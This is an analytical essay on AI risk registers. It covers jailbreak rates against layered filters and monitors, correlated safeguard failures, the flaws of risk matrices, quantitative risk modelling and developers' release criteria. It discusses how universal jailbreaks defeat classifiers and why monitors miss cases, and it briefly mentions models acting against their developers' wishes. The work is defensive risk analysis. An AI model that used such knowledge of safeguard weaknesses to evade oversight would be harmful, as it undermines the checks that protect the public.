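How much a public jailbreak raises the likelihood over a year depends on how fast the developer fixes it. Suppose each attacker has a 5% chance of beating a filter, attacks are spread evenly over the year, and every attacker uses a public jailbreak while it works. If the developer fixes the jailbreak after two weeks, the average chance over the year rises from 5% to about 9%. If the fix takes six months, the average rises to about 53%. An assessor therefore needs to know the usual time to a fix, as well as the block rate, to estimate the likelihood over a year.

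### Layers that share weaknesses

Developers layer several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let through 0.1% if they failed independently (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all missed the same attacks, they would let through 10%, and the second and third layers would add nothing.

Even a small weakness shared by all the layers can account for most of the attacks that get through. Suppose that a shared weakness lets 2% of attacks past all three layers, and that the layers are independent for the rest. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, together they let through about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that fully independent layers would.

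Tests show that extra layers of safeguards help. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red teamers' prompts against different set-ups. The success rate was only about 16% even on a model without any safety training, partly because the red teamers had often changed the meaning of the original question. It fell to 14% with refusal training, 2% with a classifier on requests as well, and 0.5% with a classifier on answers too, which caught about three-quarters of what the earlier layers had missed.

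OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 monitor allow a rough check on independence. The monitor examines both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and OpenAI reports the share of high-risk test cases it caught from each and overall. The overall figure is higher than either of the others, which suggests that a case counts as caught if either check flags it. On that reading, the misses are:

| Topic | Missed from the prompt | Missed from the answer | Missed by both, if independent | Missed overall |
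|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In biology, the two checks together missed about four times as many cases as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, the second check added almost nothing. This is unsurprising, since the same monitor performs both checks and some cases are hard to catch at either one. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so the miss rates would not apply to ordinary traffic. But an assessor who multiplied the two checks' miss rates in cybersecurity would have estimated a combined rate of 5.1%, when the measured rate was 19.4%.

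Developers try to make layers fail in different ways, which is why OpenAI trains the model's own refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between the detector reading the model's internal activity and an ordinary classifier than between two ordinary classifiers, even though they had trained both on similar data. Combining the detector with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers tuned the mix on the same data they scored it on, so the measured benefit is probably a little too high.

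### What favours the safeguards

The repeated-attempts formula is pessimistic in counting a single success as a win for the attacker. For row A, one forbidden answer is unlikely to be enough. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help with problems at many steps. It estimates that a serious cyber attack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

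Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model of a project that has many steps. Their most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and the chance of getting twenty would be about 0.004%. They call the model illustrative because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The model also shows why they worry most about universal jailbreaks, since a method that works 95% of the time would have about a 60% chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row.

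Bans limit how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI can put an account that repeatedly triggers its monitors under closer review, restrict what it can do, or close it. If a developer closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 5% chance per try has about a 23% chance of at least one success, compared with 92% over 50 tries. The attacker can open another account, so bans work better when the developer verifies users' identities. They do little against an attack that the monitors don't detect.

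Getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. But an assessor can't rely on this drop, because with blocking switched off, OpenAI's best automated jailbreak left GPT-5.6 Sol solving 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

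Most people give up early. Of the 13,960 users Anthropic counted in its public demo, only 339 passed the first question and four finished all eight, or about one user in 3,500. Many of the others were probably curious, and a determined group would stay longer or hire an expert. Still, each extra hour of effort reduces the number of people able and willing to finish, which is the main reason to value UK AISI's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours.

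UK AISI adds that a delay is useful even if safeguards eventually fail, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Building a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so weakly guarded models will probably catch up with today's best models.

### What tests cannot measure

Red-team results show what happens when someone attacks a model, but not how many people will try, because red teamers are invited, paid and told what to attack. The number of serious attempts has to come from other sources, such as police work, past attacks or the developer's own logs. Logs are an imperfect guide because they mix real attackers with novelists, researchers and bored teenagers, and they leave out anyone the monitors missed.

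A successful jailbreak doesn't always lead to harm, either. UK AISI notes that its tests record whether the model complied but don't check whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. A jailbreak success rate is therefore likely to overstate the chance that an attacker gets real help, whereas an ordinary block rate is likely to understate the chance that a persistent attacker gets through. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel out.

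### Writing the estimate in a register

How much safeguards lower likelihood depends heavily on the attackers and the date, so a single number in the residual column is too precise. The entry needs a range, the latest test and its date, and the changes that would reopen the entry.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rates the risk that its models help individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It lists the safeguards behind that judgement, which include classifiers, searches for widely available universal jailbreaks and vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers. Because the rating is in words, readers can't tell whether "very low" means one event in a hundred years or one in ten thousand. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

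This illustrative entry for row A uses the earlier case of three serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding without a filter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A user causes mass harm with the model's help |
| Inherent likelihood | 3: one event in about 33 years with the filter off |
| Residual likelihood | 1 to 2: one event in about 80 to 670 years |
| Impact | 5, with or without the filter |
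| Evidence | Red-team test of the current filter on biology requests, 12 October 2026: 5% missed |
| Assumptions | Three serious attempts a year (a guess); 1 to 10 independent tries per attacker; one success is enough |
| Reopen if | Somebody reports a universal jailbreak; the model, filter or blocking threshold changes; or six months pass |

The low end of the frequency range is based on each attacker having one try and a 5% chance of beating the filter, and the high end on ten tries and a 40% chance of beating it at least once. The true number of serious attempts could easily be ten times higher, which would mean one event in about eight years at the high end and a likelihood score of 4. But the inherent frequency would also rise tenfold, to about one event in three years. The estimate that the filter makes the event 2.5 to 20 times rarer doesn't depend on the number of serious attempts,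 so the entry should state it separately.

Assessors have to reopen the entry for each new model, even if the filter stays the same. In OpenAI's tests of refusals without the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of the prompts about severe biological misuse, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. At those rates, about a third more unsafe answers would reach the next layer with GPT-5.6 Sol.

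The register should also state the score that applies while the entry is open. If a universal jailbreak is public and unfixed, the filter may be stopping almost nobody, so the residual likelihood for row A should go back to 3 until a new test shows that a fix works.

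## Is likelihood times impact a sound way to rank severe risks?

With the filter on, row A (a user causes mass harm with the model's help) and row B (a support chatbot gives wrong opening hours) both score 5, but their expected losses could be very different. Suppose, for illustration, that mass harm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is then $10 million a year. If the chatbot makes 100 errors a year and each costs the shops $1,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, a hundredth as much.

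The tie comes from compressing very wide ranges into five-point scales. The chatbot errors are 100,000 times as frequent as mass harm, and mass harm costs ten million times as much as one chatbot error. On the rating scales, both gaps become 1 versus 5, so they cancel out when the ratings are multiplied.

### Ratings are not quantities

The ratings from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale. Like school grades, they show order but not the distance between ratings. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet the same operation looks reasonable once the words are replaced with 3 and 2. The result, 6, has no unit.

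Any other labels that rise in the same order are as legitimate as 1 to 5, so a ranking that depends on the labels can't be a fact about the risks. Suppose a new row D, "a customer needs out-patient treatment after following the chatbot's advice", has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3. It scores 6 and ranks above row A, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. If the five steps of both scales are relabelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, row D scores 5 × 25 = 125 and row A scores 1 × 625 = 625, so row A ranks first even though neither risk has changed.

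Some professions still multiply despite knowing this. Radiotherapy teams, for example, use the risk priority number from failure mode and effects analysis. An appendix to the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) lists the weaknesses of that number. Statements such as "twice the risk" and averages across raters have no formal validity. A larger number doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low, as in Row A.

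Multiplication also produces only 14 different scores across the 25 cells of a five-by-five matrix, and one score can cover very different cases. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, proposes two modest requirements for a scoring method: similar risks should get the same score, and risks with the same score should be similar. With a typical set of numerical categories, multiplied ratings meet neither requirement, and two scenarios with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

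Open-ended categories make this much worse. The top loss category in one oil-industry matrix starts at $20 million. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), such a matrix would treat a $20 million loss the same as one of $50 billion, about what BP lost from the Macondo blowout.

### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Most of the modern criticism goes back to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It also showed that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe harms are rare and frequent harms are mild.

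His example needs only a two-by-two matrix. Measure frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and call anything above 0.5 high. A hazard that is low on both counts as a low risk, and a hazard that is high on one counts as medium. Now suppose every hazard lies on a line where frequency = z − severity, and take z to be 0.75. These are some hazards on that line:

| Severity | Frequency | Frequency × severity | Rating on the matrix |
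|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Each low risk in the table is larger than each medium one, and the same is true along the whole line. The product is largest at a severity of 0.375 and falls to 0.125 at severities of 0.25 and 0.5, the edges of the low cell, so no low risk is below 0.125 and no medium risk is above it. A manager who fixes the medium risks first gets the order wrong every time, while choosing the order at random would get it right half the time.

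Cox's line is hypothetical, but real hazards often follow a similar pattern. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, note that decades of risk management have made the most serious hazards rarer, so more severe hazards are often less frequent. A register of AI risks will tend to show the same pattern, because developers put their strongest filters on the most severe risks.

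Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the reversal in real data on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood between 1987 and 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The matrix still ranked the infections correctly, since those rated medium had higher calculated risks than those rated low. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four made-up infections to fill the empty middle of the matrix. Range compression appeared even without these additions, as the "low" category included risks that differed a thousandfold. They would keep the matrix, but use it "to inform, but not drive" decisions.

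A reversal can also understate the frequent harm. Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks, rated on an older edition of the American military safety standard. One site spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the weekly leak gets a higher severity rating because each spill is larger, so it scores High and the hourly leak scores Medium. Yet the hourly leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the weekly one.

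Recolouring the cells can't fully solve this. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, explains why. Points with the same product of probability and impact lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell borders are vertical or horizontal. The curve must cut through cells, so some cells always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours.

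Cox therefore proposed three weaker conditions. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one, an intermediate colour should lie between green and red as both ratings rise, and colours should be consistent at the two extremes. For a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours, only one colouring meets these conditions. In any matrix that meets them, every cell in the lowest likelihood row must be green.

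This result is awkward for row A, which has a likelihood of 1 after the filter and so would be green however bad the harm. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so the cell includes catastrophes that will practically never happen. The theorem also assumes that impact has a maximum. On a scale without one, the same cell could contain both negligible and enormous risks, and no colour would suit them all. The military standard's current matrix breaks Cox's conditions, since it never rates a catastrophic hazard below Medium unless somebody has eliminated it. That rule is better for row A, because a busy committee would stop looking at a risk in a green cell.

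### The same risks in a different order

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 papers by petroleum engineers that recommended matrices as good practice. They found that 25 of the papers gave the worst category the highest number and five gave it the lowest. They tried both conventions on a published example about a well that loses fluid during drilling, which could have three consequences. The expected losses in the last column use the midpoints they chose for each cost, of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million.

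| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million |

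The blowout ranks last when higher scores mean worse risks and first when lower scores do. Subtracting every rating from 7 reverses each scale, but it doesn't reverse the order of the products. Most organisations give the worst risks the highest scores, and on that scale the company would deal with the blowout only after the two smaller problems.

The width of the categories also matters. Thomas and colleagues kept the scoring in which worse categories get higher scores, fixed the lowest probability band at 1% or less, and made each higher band wider than the one below by a constant factor. They then varied that factor.

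| Each band is wider by a factor of | Severe fluid losses | Well-control problem | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Between the first line and the last, the well-control problem loses first place and the blowout moves from joint second to a tie for first and then to last, even though the chances and costs stay the same. No engineer could justify choosing 2.25 over 2.20 on principle, and most companies copy the bands from their own handbook. A developer that rates AI risks has no better basis for its bands, so any ranking that depends on a one-point difference deserves little weight.

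### How differently people rate the same risk

Two people with the same evidence may still give different ratings. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of matrices. Defining the terms doesn't fully solve this. In a 2009 experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, which Thomas and colleagues describe, the guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9, but participants gave the phrase probabilities from 0.43 to 0.99. Budescu and colleagues called this the "illusion of communication". Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" has no numerical definition.

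Definitions also differ between organisations. Among the petroleum papers, "frequent" meant more than once a year in one and more than once in ten years in another. People also avoid the ends of a scale. In the six petroleum papers with enough data to check, 83% of the probability ratings fell in the middle categories, though only 52% of the consequence ratings did. For a severe AI risk, this habit could turn a likelihood rating of 1 into a 2 and double the score.

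Readers also have difficulty with finished matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two measures had cut a likelihood more. Each likelihood category covered a range five times higher than the one before, as in the British government's National Risk Register.

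In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.60 questions right on average and people with a paragraph of plain text got 7.21, a gap small enough to be chance. In the second, people who saw the steps labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, and people who saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. The researchers had told both groups that each step was five times the last, but the people who saw 1 to 5 apparently forgot this or didn't use it. Professional risk managers might do better, but most participants had little experience with matrices, and too few had enough to test that.

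### What exact numbers would not fix

If assessors knew every probability and cost exactly instead of relying on ratings, multiplying them would be valid arithmetic, but it still might not be the right way to rank severe risks.

If the chatbot made 10,000 errors a year instead of 100, row B would cost $10 million a year, the same as row A on average, and the two rows would rank equally by expected loss. But a chain of shops can budget for $10 million a year, notice the errors in the first month and fix the chatbot. Row A costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. That loss would bankrupt a company worth $2 billion and leave most of the victims without compensation, and nobody could fix the filter in time to help them.

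Decision theorists have a good answer to part of this. They can weight each loss by how bad it would be, which they call its utility, rather than by its dollar amount. If the assessors judge a $10 billion loss to be 50,000 times as bad as a $1 million loss, although it is only 10,000 times as large, then row A counts for five times as much as before. The score is still likelihood times impact, but the ranking now puts the catastrophe first. The difficulty is choosing the weight, because testing a model can't determine it.

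Extra weight is also harder to justify for deaths than for money. Each of a thousand people killed in one attack loses as much as each of a thousand killed in separate accidents, so someone who ranks the attack higher needs a reason beyond the death toll. For row A, the reasons include overwhelmed hospitals, public panic and copycat attacks. These are additional harms that the assessor can include in the impact estimate instead of applying a vague penalty for size.

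Two measures from finance can rank the same two rows in opposite orders. Value at risk is the amount that a year's total losses will not exceed, with a stated probability such as 99%. At 99%, it is zero for row A, because 99.9% of years have no attack, and about $10 million for row B. A company that reported only this measure could truthfully report zero for row A. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. It is about $10 million for row B and $1 billion for row A, since one in ten of those years includes the $10 billion attack.

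The probability is the less reliable number. AI releases don't have a long enough record to measure it, so "1 in 1,000" is a judgement. Suppose the assessors think the true annual chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 270, so the expected loss is $37 million a year instead of $10 million. Nine-tenths of that $37 million comes from the 1-in-100 case. The product therefore depends mostly on how much weight the assessors give their most pessimistic estimate, and an entry that states only the middle estimate doesn't show this.

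A few years without an attack would barely correct such an estimate. Assessors who estimate very small probabilities also have to allow for mistakes in their analysis. Suppose an assessor argues that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the assessor's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so refining the one-in-a-million calculation would barely change the total.

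### The case for keeping the matrix

When Bratvold presented the criticisms to petroleum engineers, several replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he answered that matrices "mean we are having the wrong conversation." Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss their risks will help, but they found no published study in which matrices improved decisions.

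Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on the task. A company with 60 assorted risks needs a quick way to find the dozen that deserve an afternoon each, and most of its mistakes in that first pass will involve risks near the middle. A release decision usually depends on a handful of severe risks that each deserve weeks of work. A matrix saves almost no time there, and the situation is close to Cox's worst case, in which rare catastrophes and frequent nuisances share one grid.

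Better labels are an easy improvement. If each step on a scale is a constant multiple of the one before, an assessor can validly multiply labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and Sutherland and colleagues showed that ordinary readers make better comparisons with them. But rows A and B still tie, at 1 × 625 and 625 × 1, because the scale has too few steps. A longer scale in powers of ten separates them, with row A at 10⁻³ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁷ dollars a year and row B at 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. Rounding remains a problem, since two risks in the same cell can differ by up to a hundredfold if every step on both scales is a factor of ten. Harms such as injuries, lost trust and political damage also don't come in units that an assessor can multiply by ten.

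Another repair is to have the register's owners review every row with the top impact rating, whatever its product. The car-industry method has such a rule for severity ratings of 9 and 10. The rule would catch row A without depending on a likelihood that nobody can estimate well. But on Curtis and Carey's scale a single death rates 5, so the rule would put a workplace accident that kills one person on the same list as an attack that kills thousands. A team that wants to avoid the review also has a reason to rate a harm 4 instead of 5. The rule works better with a separate top level for mass casualties, defined strictly enough that two teams would agree on what belongs there. It still can't rank the rows it selects.

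### Limits on probability instead of a product

A register can also keep likelihood and impact separate and never multiply them. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe two ways for a developer to state its risk tolerance. They prefer a product of probability and severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest describing the harmful scenario in words and limiting its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

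Aviation regulators work this way. The Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. An aircraft maker can't make up for a higher rate by reducing flight delays. Regulators never compare a crash with a nuisance under this rule, so the tie between rows A and B can't arise.

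A developer must set a probability limit carefully. The 10% in the example would allow a 65% chance of at least one such event in ten years, which few governments would accept. Risks that each meet their own limit also add up. If a developer has 20 independent severe scenarios, each just within a limit of 1% a year, the chance that at least one happens in a year is about 18%. So the developer also needs a limit on the total, and a way to stop people from splitting one scenario into five smaller ones that each pass. Most importantly, the aviation limit works because engineers can test parts, count flight hours and investigate crashes, whereas AI developers have to estimate the probability some other way.

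### Ranges and curves

A range is more honest than a point estimate, and it can still be enough to rank two risks. If row A's annual chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, its expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million. The original row B has an expected loss of $100,000, so row A ranks higher throughout the range, despite the hundredfold uncertainty. If a third row had an expected loss of $20 million a year, the range would not show whether row A was the larger risk, and the assessors would know they needed better evidence or another reason to choose.

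A range of expected losses still mixes likelihood with impact. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which shows for each size of loss the chance of losing at least that much in a year. Row A's curve would stay at about 0.1% for every loss up to $10 billion, while row B's would start near 100% and drop to zero a little above its yearly total. The curves would make it clear that row A is a rare, ruinous risk and row B is a routine one.

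*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a hierarchy of methods from the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At the lowest level, an analyst only identifies the worst case. At level 5, the analyst draws an exceedance curve for each plausible set of assumptions, which shows decision-makers both the probability of each loss and how uncertain that probability is. For row A, one curve might put the probability at 1%, another at 0.1% and a third at 0.01%. This avoids a false middle figure, but it takes far more work, and a committee that sees estimates spanning a hundredfold range still has to decide which to plan for.

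### Putting numbers on AI risk

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate AI risks as probabilities and losses. Wisakanto and colleagues split the probability of a harmful scenario into the chances that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. A workbook combines the assessors' banded estimates into a report card. The method still ends in a matrix of likelihood and severity, but its ten levels stand for stated odds and run up to global catastrophe, which removes the worst of the range compression at the top of the scale.

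The nonprofit SaferAI goes further towards fully quantifying risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a six-step method. They argue that AI companies set thresholds on a model's capabilities, which are only the source of a risk, and never on the risk itself.

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
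2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Pick indicators that could show how much AI helps, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
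6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times.

The output is a distribution, which allows statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year". For each factor, the experts give a most likely value and the two ends of a confidence interval. They estimate separately, compare their reasons and then revise. Because few people know both AI and a field such as cyber crime, Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators after comparing them with human experts. This is inexpensive, but ten runs of one model aren't independent, so close agreement among them shouldn't narrow the range by much.

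The simulation matters because errors in the factors can partly cancel or compound. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or three times too low. If all four were off by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the comparable range for the product is about nine times either way. An annual loss with a central estimate of $100 million could then plausibly be as low as $11 million or as high as $900 million. If the same experts were too optimistic about all four factors, the error would be closer to 81 times than nine.

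*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated total risk above the level without AI. In the models, AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed, so AI appeared to increase both the number of attacks and the harm from each. AI helped most with three of the fourteen attack tactics in MITRE's standard catalogue: getting into a system, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage.

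The researchers call these results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals, because an error in the assumed number of criminals, for example, affects the estimates both with and without AI. The results also describe the AI of 2025, so a developer would need new estimates for the much stronger models it now releases.

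The method's main advantage over a score is that its predictions can be proved wrong. A prediction that AI will raise losses tenfold fails if recorded losses stay flat, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is consistent with almost any outcome. This works for ordinary cyber crime, where losses occur every year. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, and that for biological weapons the main evidence is the lack of recent attacks, which sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because thirty years without an attack rule out only rates above about one in ten a year at the usual 95% confidence. A row A estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times lower, so this record can't test it, and those thirty years contained almost no capable AI.

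Some researchers measure the cost of an attack instead of estimating its probability. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI-powered cyber attacks, asked experts which steps take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and then measured how much cheaper AI makes those steps. Cost is easier to test than likelihood, but a risk register would still need an estimate of how many more people would attack if attacks became cheaper.

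In a February 2026 Oxford review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues describe the modelling of frontier AI risk as still nascent. They ask how developers can capture how risks interact, and how they can combine evidence as different as test scores, usage logs and incident reports in one model. Nobody has settled when to rely on expert judgement for rare and severe events. Numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, particularly in comparisons between different kinds of harm. Discrimination and rights violations are hard to estimate clearly in any form, and loss of control over AI has no relevant history to draw on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, shows that researchers are still working on the basics. It cites methods for averaging the forecasts of several models and tests of language models as simulated experts.

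Regulators have so far let developers choose the format. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and its examples run from the single word "moderate" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros. Their review found no specific guidance on how to present an estimate so that readers can use it and still see the uncertainty. One developer could therefore report row A as "moderate" while another reported a 0.01% to 1% annual chance of $10 billion in damage, and a regulator could not tell which model was more dangerous.

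## What must residual risk look like before a model may be released?

An acceptance criterion is the stated condition under which residual risk is low enough to go ahead. AI developers have nothing comparable to the numerical limit that American regulators set on aircraft failures. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published criteria for releasing their most capable models, and all four rely on people judging that the remaining risk is acceptable. The companies differ in what those people must weigh and what they compare the new model with.

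### Google

When a model reaches one of the capability levels for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a residual risk assessment, repeating these steps as needed. Google lists five factors the assessment could take into account. The last column below relates each factor to the formula for row A, where N is the number of serious attempts, a is the share that would succeed without a filter, p is the chance that the filter fails and S is the harm.

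| Factor | Google's example or explanation | Term it affects |
|---|---|---|
| How well the safeguards work | Tests of refusals and jailbreaks suggest that attackers are unlikely to get through | p |
| How likely and how serious misuse, later gains in capability and failures of the safeguards would be | Somebody circumvents, deactivates or subverts a safeguard | All four |
| The scope of the release | A small private release may pose much less risk than a public one | N |
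| What other public models can do, and how well their developers guard them | A rival's model is at the same level with weaker safeguards | None |
| How often related events have happened, and how bad they were | Data suggest that people rarely try to misuse models at this level | N and S |

Google releases the model only after an internal review finds the residual risk acceptable. As quoted earlier, safeguards against misuse must have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. A model at a Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case, a structured, assessable argument that the severe risks are now acceptable.

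This wording suits a filter because it concerns the likelihood of harm, while the severity stays as the capability level set it. The word "increase" means that Google compares the world with the release to the world without it. In the register entry for row A, one event in about 80 to 670 years still gets past the filter, so the release adds between 0.0015 and 0.012 events a year. Google gives no numerical threshold for judging whether this passes. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

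Under the fifth factor, Google would accept weaker safeguards if data showed few attempts at misuse. But a low count from earlier models may be a poor guide to misuse of a stronger one, because people had less reason to misuse models that were less useful to them.

Google has a separate list for models that might act against their developer's wishes. It includes the model's own propensities but leaves out other companies' models. Leaving them out makes sense because an attacker whom Google turns away can go to a rival, but a badly behaved model at a rival doesn't make Google's model safer. The rule for these models also covers high-risk internal use, such as having a model build Google's security infrastructure, whereas the rule on misuse safeguards covers only releases outside the company.

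Google has to be satisfied with the security of the model's weights as well as the safeguards around the model. It can meet its recommended security level or judge a lower level adequate, for example because that level matches what other developers do for similar models. A company could therefore pass with poor security if every other developer's security were equally poor.

### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

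OpenAI's first rules looked much more like a risk register. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which OpenAI (2023) adopted that December, staff graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. A scorecard recorded the grades before and after mitigations (OpenAI's word for safeguards).

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. If the grade before mitigation was high, OpenAI also had to tighten its security, because anyone who stole the weights would get the model without its safeguards.

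OpenAI planned to grade a model's risk before mitigation by testing versions it had fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards. It planned to grade the risk after mitigation by running the same tests on the safeguarded model. In 2025 OpenAI called this second step "flawed" and abandoned it.

For example, suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 test questions about weapons, and only two after refusal training. Its grade drops, perhaps from high to low. But the testers asked the questions plainly, and somebody with a universal jailbreak would still get about 60 answers. The retest therefore covers only people who ask once and give up. It also misses some safeguards that work. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that restricting a model to trusted users might be an effective mitigation, but that restriction wouldn't change how many test questions the model answers.

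The scorecard also made it easy to mistakenly lower the impact score because of a filter. In the CBRN category, a high grade meant the model could help anyone with basic training create a threat, and a medium grade meant it could only improve the work of existing experts. A filter doesn't change which of these abilities a model has.

Still, the 2023 rule had a virtue that later rules lost. Anyone who saw the scorecard could check whether a release complied with it.

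### "Sufficiently minimize"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models by what they can do before safeguards, using only two grades, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its operations. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

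The grade after mitigation gave way to a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways in which severe harm could come about, match each one to safeguards, record how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk along with any limits of the evidence. For harm by malicious users, the report can rest on one or more of three claims:

- Users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
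- Monitoring catches malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people with access won't use the model for severe harm.

The monitoring claim concerns impact as well as likelihood. It is much more plausible for a long fraud campaign than for row A, where the attacker may need only ten good answers.

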